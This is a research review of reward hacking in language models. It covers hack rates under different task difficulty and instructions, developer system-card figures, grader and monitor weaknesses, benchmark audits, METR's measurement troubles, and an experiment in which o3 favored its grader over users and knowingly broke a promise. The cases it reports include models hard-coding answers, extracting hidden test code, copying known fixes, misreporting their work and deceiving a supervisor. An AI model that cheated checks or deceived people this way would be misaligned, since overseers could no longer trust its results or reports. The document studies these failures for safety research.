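Task difficulty can reverse an apparent trend in hack rates. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it can't solve honestly and never cheats on the others. If it can solve half the tasks in a benchmark honestly, its hack rate is 5%. If a better model has the same inclination to cheat but can solve 90% of them, its rate is 1%. If its developers then give it harder tasks, the rate goes back up. Gabor and colleagues recognize this problem and say hacking in newer Anthropic models may have moved to harder tasks.

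Thaman tested the effect of difficulty directly by giving the same models harder versions of his tasks. The available exploits stayed the same, but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The hack rate rose in all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but increases in all 13 models would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. The selection formula predicts this pattern, though Thaman observed finished models rather than a training run.

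Unfair tests have a similar effect. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected some correct solutions or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of these nine, but on only 0.7% of the other problems. *ImpossibleBench* removes differences in honest ability by using tasks that no model can solve honestly. It is therefore better than an ordinary benchmark for comparing how readily models cheat when they can't succeed otherwise, but it provides little evidence of what they do on tasks they can solve.

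Models don't always cheat when a task is hard. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes honest methods more effective. But the rate was only 16.3% on a classification task whose data contained no signal, where honest methods presumably could achieve little. To cheat, a model may need to see a promising shortcut as well as lack a good honest method.

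Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal sign of this pressure. In three open models, they used everyday stories without cheating to identify a pattern of activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. The pattern also grew stronger in the turns before a hack on difficult or impossible coding tasks. Reducing it moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, which suggests that the pattern helps cause cheating in that model. Reducing it further made the model treat failing tests as if they had passed. The pattern was less informative in GPT-OSS-20B, where it distinguished hacks from honest successes but not from honest failures.

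### Instructions and a permitted way out

Hack rates also depend on whether a model has a clear alternative to cheating. On one set of impossible programming problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs under loose instructions, but in 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty tests. The same prompt lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

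Zhong and colleagues then gave models a way to end a task and ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Many of the OpenAI models' hacks therefore seem to have happened because the models had no acceptable way to stop.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similar differences between developers. In their three impossible settings, permission to give up or skip a task greatly reduced hacking by OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on hacking by the other models or slightly increased it. The option worked best on data entry, where the hacking rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on programming problems.

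Telling models not to use the exploit available in each setting reduced hacking in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This nearly eliminated invalid sales but had little effect on the programming problems. Developers usually can't name every exploit in advance, so such instructions would probably help less in practice. In *BAITBENCH*, a more general instruction to use valid methods lowered the hacking rate by only about 6 percentage points overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

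Almost all of these tasks include an opportunity to cheat that the researchers planted or knew about. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models are clearly able to behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. Sensitivity to the prompt adds to this uncertainty, since two studies could find opposite trends just because one gave clearer instructions.

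### Rates that developers publish

Developers can run the same test on successive models before release, and some publish the results in system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview hacked less than all its previous models on two sets of impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the system card, the rates were:

| Test | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
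|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | No instruction against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview was the more capable model, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating. It also responded better to instructions. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer-use tasks when told not to, and the reason isn't clear from the figures alone. Anthropic chose both the tests and the training, and may have trained Mythos Preview against behavior that resembled these tests. In that case, an improvement would still be real, but it might not extend to other exploits.

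Comparisons across system cards also require care. Anthropic (2025) corrected its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that September because the original gave wrong numbers for an impossible-task test. Later cards include other measures, such as how often models misbehave during internal use. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during such use, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. This rate can't be compared with the 37.5% for Mythos Preview on impossible coding tasks, because most ordinary requests give a model little reason to cheat.

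Another measure is whether models describe their finished work honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that Fable 5 reports its work much more honestly, but not necessarily that it cheats less, since a model can cheat and then describe the hack honestly.

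OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. thezvi argues that similar scores can hide a decline if models are getting better at recognizing tests. This is reasonable, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether it happened here.

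Gray Swan's tracker compares models from several developers on the same 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the tracker's December 2026 results. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hack rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and some open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly. Grok 4 and Claude were also at opposite ends of the ranking in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Such large and fairly persistent differences suggest that a developer's training choices matter at least as much as general capability.

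None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability on cheating in the newest models. Successive models from one developer may take the same test, but their training differs. The before-and-after pairs share a base model, but reasoning training changes both what a model can do and what it has learned to do to get a reward. The reasoning-effort experiment keeps the model's training fixed, and it found only a weak tendency for more thinking to increase cheating.

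### Hacks that nobody counts

A more capable model might also cheat in ways that a study fails to detect. Greater skill raises the measured rate in the comparison between attempts and successes, but it can lower the rate when a study relies on someone noticing the hack. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem for successful hacks, because a model can pass an impossible test only by cheating, however obscure the method.

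*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into test environments so that a program can determine whether a model used one. This removes most of the uncertainty about whether models use the planted exploits, but it doesn't help detect exploits the researchers didn't think of, which are the ones Wentworth would expect to remain.

Thaman checked his monitoring program by manually reviewing 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and he found no hacks in the unflagged ones. This audit would probably have exposed a high rate of missed hacks, but not necessarily a low one. The chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would have been about 5% if 6% of the unflagged runs had contained a hack, but about 36% if 2% had. The average rate he detected was 6.5%, so even at 2%, missed hacks would have been more than a quarter as common as the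 ones he counted.

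## Whether checking keeps up as models improve

The accuracy of the checker limits both counts of reward hacks and any training meant to discourage them. Millidge, Leike and Christiano all expect checking to stay ahead because checking work is easier than producing it. Several groups have measured how well AI models judge each other's work. A checker that nobody improves falls behind as models get stronger, so whether checking keeps up depends largely on how hard it is to update the checker.

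### What the gap measures

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system can judge answers and how well it can produce them. Measuring the judging half takes some care. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A grader that accepts every answer makes the right decision 80% of the time, although it hasn't checked anything. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

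balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

The grader that accepts everything scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. A grader that accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones scores ½ × (90% + 70%) = 80%.

Guessing scores 50% when the only choices are accept and reject, but almost nothing when the question is open, so raw scores for checking and answering aren't directly comparable. If the second grader checks answers with 80% accuracy but can answer only 60% of such questions itself, the 20-point gap in favor of checking disappears after adjusting for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect judgment scores 100%, the grader's 80% becomes 60%.

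Training goes wrong when the grader accepts too many of the wrong answers it actually receives. The gap between judging and producing doesn't quite measure this, because a grader could be far better at judging than at producing and still miss most of a stronger model's mistakes.

### A fixed checker and stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each then graded a sample of answers from all 15, chosen so that half were correct where possible. The graders were given the question and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

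Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch. In mathematics, the grader Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5%, which is little better than guessing. The researchers used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. The grader also had more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so using a larger model as the grader doesn't guarantee that it will catch a smaller model's mistakes.

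This seems to happen because weak models make mistakes that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks right.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a grader helps when it filters a model's answers. They compared the share of correct answers before filtering with the share among the answers the grader accepted. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts a fraction t of the correct ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share after filtering is

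pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The following invented numbers assume that the grader always accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Correct before filtering | Wrong answers rejected | Correct after filtering | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 70% | 14% | 9 points |
| 40% | 70% | 67% | 27 points |
| 80% | 70% | 92% | 12 points |
| 80% | 30% | 84% | 4 points |

The grader can help a very weak model only a little, because the model gives few correct answers to keep. Part of the decline for strong models occurs because they give few wrong answers to remove. The rest occurs because their mistakes are harder to catch, as the last two rows show.

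With GPT-4o as the grader, weak to medium models gained the most. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. This is good news for developers who want to save money, but less encouraging for anyone who wants to supervise the strongest models, because neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved a strong model's results by more than about 10 points.

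The study also casts some doubt on the reason for expecting checking to be easier than solving. Someone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without having to find them again, but the graders tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, when a grader rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. On problems of medium difficulty, the graders' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with their ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at around 65%, even for the most capable graders in the study. Developers would most need graders on tasks the model can rarely solve, because training teaches exploits fastest there, but graders of this kind would be least reliable on those tasks.

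None of the wrong answers came from a model trained to fool its grader, so the same graders would probably do worse in reinforcement learning. But the graders couldn't run code or look anything up, and even the most capable of them are now well out of date. The pattern still held for reasoning models, though longer reasoning helped the graders somewhat.

One response is to give the grader more computation too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system for checking AI-written mathematics. It aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting at most a small, fixed share of valid ones. It is strict because research agents build on results the grader has already accepted. If each of 20 accepted lemmas independently has a 5% chance of being false, there is a 64% chance that at least one is false.

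Checking would also be easier if AI-written research came with better evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Recognizing facts

Checking answers has a more durable advantage over producing them on questions of fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this factual gap from computational gaps, as in factoring, and aesthetic gaps, as when people recognize great prose they couldn't write. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and taught them to eight open models from four families.

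The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up and the models became good at both tasks, so a shrinking gap between the two is not always a bad sign. When the researchers switched the training to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then stabilized.

Commercial models show the same pattern. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Rescaled so that random guessing gets 0%, its checking accuracy is 68%, still about 18 points higher than its accuracy at giving the scores itself.

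Recognition is least reliable when a wrong answer resembles the right one. After the researchers changed an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. Similarly, when commercial models were tested on Billboard's weekly song chart, they were less likely to reject a wrong song for a position if it had held that position in a nearby week. More reasoning didn't eliminate the problem, and it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept statements in general, including false ones.

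Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another. On stock market prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance.

These results support Millidge's view that models easily learn what they need to recognize a good answer. That knowledge alone isn't enough to judge a new program, which a grader can't have seen in training. The grader may have learned how sorting algorithms work, for example, but it still has to work out whether the new one is correct.

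### Whether the advantage has reversed for code

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that checking a coding agent's solution has become harder than producing it. Agents can now easily generate complex candidate solutions, but it is hard to tell reliably whether those solutions do what the user wants.

The Qwen team compares writing a plausible candidate with establishing that it is correct, whereas complexity theorists compare finding a correct solution with checking it. A program that merely looks finished has probably always been easier to write than to verify, so the team's claim could be true even if correct programs are still harder to write than to check. But the team's comparison is the relevant one for training, because the grader receives candidates and has to sort the correct ones from the rest.

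The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. This gives the argument little support, because the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. It was also just as true when models were weak, so it can't explain why checking would have become harder.

The team's more useful contribution is its description of a good grader. The grader must be scalable, meaning it uses few enough resources to run throughout training. It must be faithful, meaning its scores reflect everything the user wants. It must also be robust, meaning its judgments stay accurate on unusual or adversarial inputs and as the model being trained gets stronger.

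According to the team, existing graders usually have only two of these qualities. Test suites are cheap and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are cheap and more faithful, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The team seems to overstate the robustness of test suites, since many of the known hacks defeated one.

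*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets similar requirements and claims that only formal domains meet them today, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Its simulation helps to explain why robustness matters. A judge picks the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers, using scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true quality, and achieves 50.2% of the gain that a perfect judge would. Because the judge's errors are random, a longer search doesn't make the selected answers worse. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, true quality eventually fell, because a learned grader's errors follow patterns that optimization can exploit.

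Program execution probably doesn't belong on that list, because a finite set of test runs isn't a sound check. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) mentions an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The benchmark stored predictable values, so the agent's version recomputed them on request instead of storing them. It ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test.

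### Four graders for coding agents

The Qwen team tried a different grader for each of four kinds of programming work. For fixing bugs in real software projects, it added two checks to ordinary tests. The first was an AI judge that looked for faulty tasks before training. The judge was good at detecting unclear instructions but worse at determining whether the tests matched the instructions. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Removing faulty tasks saves computation and leaves less room for exploits.

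The second check was a monitor that examined everything the agent did. The team had already closed some loopholes, and tampering with the testing software no longer helped agents pass. They tried it in 8.3% of attempts and passed only 41.5% of those, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. But they looked up an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts and passed 72.3% of those. The monitor compared each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and training reduced the reward for any attempt that matched. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer read recent attempts to find new tricks, and the team added the recurring ones to the list.

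Training with the monitor produced these average results on three benchmarks:

| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total (the sum of the two rows above it) went down. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse, although the model apparently fixed many more bugs honestly.

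The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because an attempt counted as clean if it didn't trigger the monitor, and training had taught the model not to trigger it. The clean rate would also have gone up if the model had learned a trick that the monitor missed. Held-out tests like those in *SpecBench* could help show whether this happened.

For web pages, the team first used AI judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. Models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click through each page in a real browser and built a judge to score the recording. Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their output didn't keep growing.

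The web page results also show that a judge can be accurate on average but unreliable in individual cases. Using a detailed checklist, AI judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning uses the individual scores, so ranking models well overall doesn't make a judge safe to train against.

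The third grader was the user. The team collected about 125,000 sessions in which the company's own senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had a model label the engineers' reactions. After the initial requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. On one internal benchmark, the success rate was 14.8% with ordinary imitation of this data and 28.1% with training on the positive and negative reactions. The team calls users the most faithful graders because they know what they wanted. That seems right about their intentions, but users can only complain about defects they notice, as with Wentworth's air conditioner.

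The fourth kind of work was writing whole programs from a description. An AI evaluator turned the description into a checklist and inspected the program, and the team compared its scores with the results of existing test suites. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%. But its choices were no better on average, because when it chose wrongly, it chose worse programs than before. Even more detailed instructions lowered the share to 59.6%.

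The team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the grader along with the model. Its results fit that conclusion but don't fully test it. In the monitoring experiment, the team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so we can't tell how long a fixed one would have worked. The results are also good evidence for Christiano's side, since the grader usually got better when the team worked on a weakness, but the team had to find the weakness first. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that adding more AI reviewers can't remove this problem if they all rely on the same incomplete description of what the program should do.

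### Checking the tests themselves

The benchmarks that developers use to compare coding models are also graders, and OpenAI's audits show how much work it takes to check them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real projects. To select them in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what this process missed. The company chose 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test accepted only solutions that contained a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features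 that the description left out.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning included information from the release notes of a later version of the software. Like the usual kind of exploit, remembering an answer raises the score without showing any skill at the task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to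 be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Most of these faults make a grader reject good work. But for 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Another 24.7% had other faults, mainly tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post about an independent audit of the full set, reports that a fairly similar share of the tasks, 15% to 24%, is unsolvable for such reasons.

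The top score of 80.3% looks odd because a model that solved every task except those 24.7% would score 75.3%. The top model must therefore have passed at least a fifth of them. Some of those passes could be lucky or sensible guesses. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

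OpenAI says flaws like these are now easier to find because capable models can inspect tests in much greater depth. Its agents found most of what the engineers found, but they did worst on tests that check too little. They named this as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. Such tests let a model pass with a wrong answer, so AI reviewers seem to be weakest on the faults that matter most for reward hacking.

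### One model, three estimates

Even when a grader detects cheating, it may not be able to recover what an honest attempt would have shown. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

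| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that scoring the model this way would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the other result, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

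Each way of scoring cheated runs has a problem. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out is only fair if the model cheats on a random selection of tasks. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, of which there are few. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

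METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. Other evidence can therefore partly make up for a compromised test, but in this case OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied the benchmark results.

### The argument from caught hacks

Defenders of Millidge's view can point out that the public knows about these hacks because someone caught them. METR noticed o3's suspiciously high scores, Anthropic's classifiers found the special cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, and an AI auditor identified the fixes Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up. The checker didn't always have to be more capable than the model it checked, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged some of o3's hacks. This fits Christiano's claim that even a hard-to-find flaw can be easy to confirm once someone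 points it out.

METR similarly finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior reassuring about OpenAI's oversight. It reasons that if OpenAI can detect and report this misbehavior, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of the model with revealing relevant incidents.

Many of the known hacks were easy to recognize because the model explained what it was doing. METR wrote of o3 that, without such an explanation, a reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code carefully. METR expects that it might eventually lose confidence in its own manual reviews. Sometimes models were caught by luck rather than by checking. By Rogero's account, a crash exposed OpenAI's models in July 2026.

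The bigger problem is that a hack nobody detected can't appear in the sample. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the results of two detection methods, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. METR's AI monitor found four hacks and its search for high scores found three, with two in common. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. With such small numbers, the true figure could easily be higher. The calculation also can't account for hacks that both methods tend to miss, such as a subtle exploit that produces an ordinary score.

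The effort that checking takes also limits what caught hacks can show about training. OpenAI's engineers did about 1,400 reviews to check the flagged tasks in a single benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1's grader had to score more than five million attempts. People can't examine that many attempts closely, so they have to find exploits in a sample and then improve the automatic grader, as the Qwen team did. This can work well for exploits that are common in the sample, but rare ones can spread for some time before anyone sees them.

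METR also warned in 2025 that penalizing the cheating a developer detects can make cheating less visible. A model that seems to cheat much less than GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be more honest or just harder to catch, and METR says such a result might make it more worried. To tell the difference, METR would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a model's release.

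## What models know about their own cheating

Detecting a hack doesn't show whether the model misjudged what the user wanted or judged correctly and cheated anyway. Millidge's case depends heavily on the premise that AI systems understand human values. If models cheat because they misunderstand, that is evidence against the premise. If they know better and still cheat, the premise can still be true, but understanding what people want isn't enough to make a system do it.

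### METR's questions to o3

METR asked o3 ten times whether a cheating plan it had produced adhered to the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. All ten answers were about the same plan, so they show that o3's verdict was stable, but not how often it recognizes its own hacks. METR thought o3 seemed aware of its cheating on many other tasks too, but on some tasks o3 reliably maintained that it had done what the user wanted. It may have misjudged those tasks, or it may have been defending what it had already done.

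METR also tried giving o3 clearer instructions on the task of speeding up a program, where o3 cheated in every ordinary run. METR added a different instruction to each version of the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
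| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use this work to fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The experiment shows that o3 usually planned to cheat even after METR had told it not to. It was too small to determine which instruction works best, because with 14 hacks in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

METR cautions that the story about Alzheimer's disease was contrived in a way that o3 could probably recognize, so o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. METR also notes that OpenAI's systems occasionally flagged a prompt as a usage policy violation, and that it reran those prompts. If the flags were more common when o3 was planning a hack, the true rates are higher than the table suggests. The results also come from only one task and one model. Another model, GPT-5, almost stopped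 cheating on one set of impossible problems when it had stricter instructions.

### Setting the grader against the user

METR's results don't show what o3 was trying to do. It may have been trying to satisfy the grader, but this is hard to tell from ordinary tasks, because when the grader rewards what the user wants, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one trying to satisfy the user.

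*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment on o3, which separated the two by changing what the model believed. The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and meeting transcripts, because a capable model might disbelieve the grader's preferences if the prompt simply stated them, or suspect a test. In one set of documents, the grader rewards Python code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leaders want double ones. The other set reverses the preferences. Python treats both kinds of quotation mark the same, so neither choice makes the code better.

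The researchers had first tried documents about only one party, but the models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leaders must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Documents in which two parties disagree rule out this inference.

Let R be the share of answers that use a feature f, such as single quotation marks. The preference for the grader is then

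gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

If a model uses single quotation marks 70% of the time under the first set of documents and 20% under the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties and negative if it follows the other party. For most comparisons, the researchers replaced each rate R with its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

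To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Changes in the gap during training are therefore probably better evidence than its size at any one time.

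The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's preference for the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law) rose between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. Its preferences among those other parties changed much less. But the rise was uneven across tasks, and on those that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that o3's preference for the grader over users had strengthened was only 17%.

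Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the test scenario, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders demand.

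| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had trained on any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty prevented most of the lying. This suggests that the late checkpoint had already been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing.

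In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded a broken commitment as a failure. It predicted that the tests would fail if it stayed honest, called its own plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was so clear. In another example, the model recalled the grader's preference but not the leaders', so it doesn't always have the leaders' wishes in mind when it sides with the grader.

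The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often while working, which could explain part of the increase. When the researchers kept only answers that recalled a preference correctly, the preference for the grader still rose. But this filter left almost none of the early checkpoint's answers on many tasks, which weakens the check. The study also covers only one training run and mostly short tasks.

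The study's other result connects this preference to reward hacking. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding problems where the models could edit the tests, and both learned to cheat. When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, the original gpt-oss-120b showed an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favor, and the version that had learned to cheat showed a gap of 86. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them to care about graders more generally, although the effect in Kimi was small.

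### From knowledge to motivation

These results support Millidge's premise that models know human values. When METR asked o3 about its plan, o3 judged it as most people would, and the late checkpoint could describe a broken promise as deception. But the results count against the inference that a model that knows human values will act on them. Like the biologist in Soares's comparison, o3 could understand what users wanted without making that its aim.

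This weakens the full alignment-further thesis more than it weakens Millidge's own arguments, which are mostly about knowing values. His defenders can also point out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. The checkpoints show what happened when developers rewarded capabilities without using the model's understanding of values to correct it. METR describes one way to use that understanding, in which one model identifies which of another's attempts are cheating and developers train against those. But developers already have commercial reasons to stop reward hacking, and METR takes its persistence across several companies as a sign that stopping it may not be easy.

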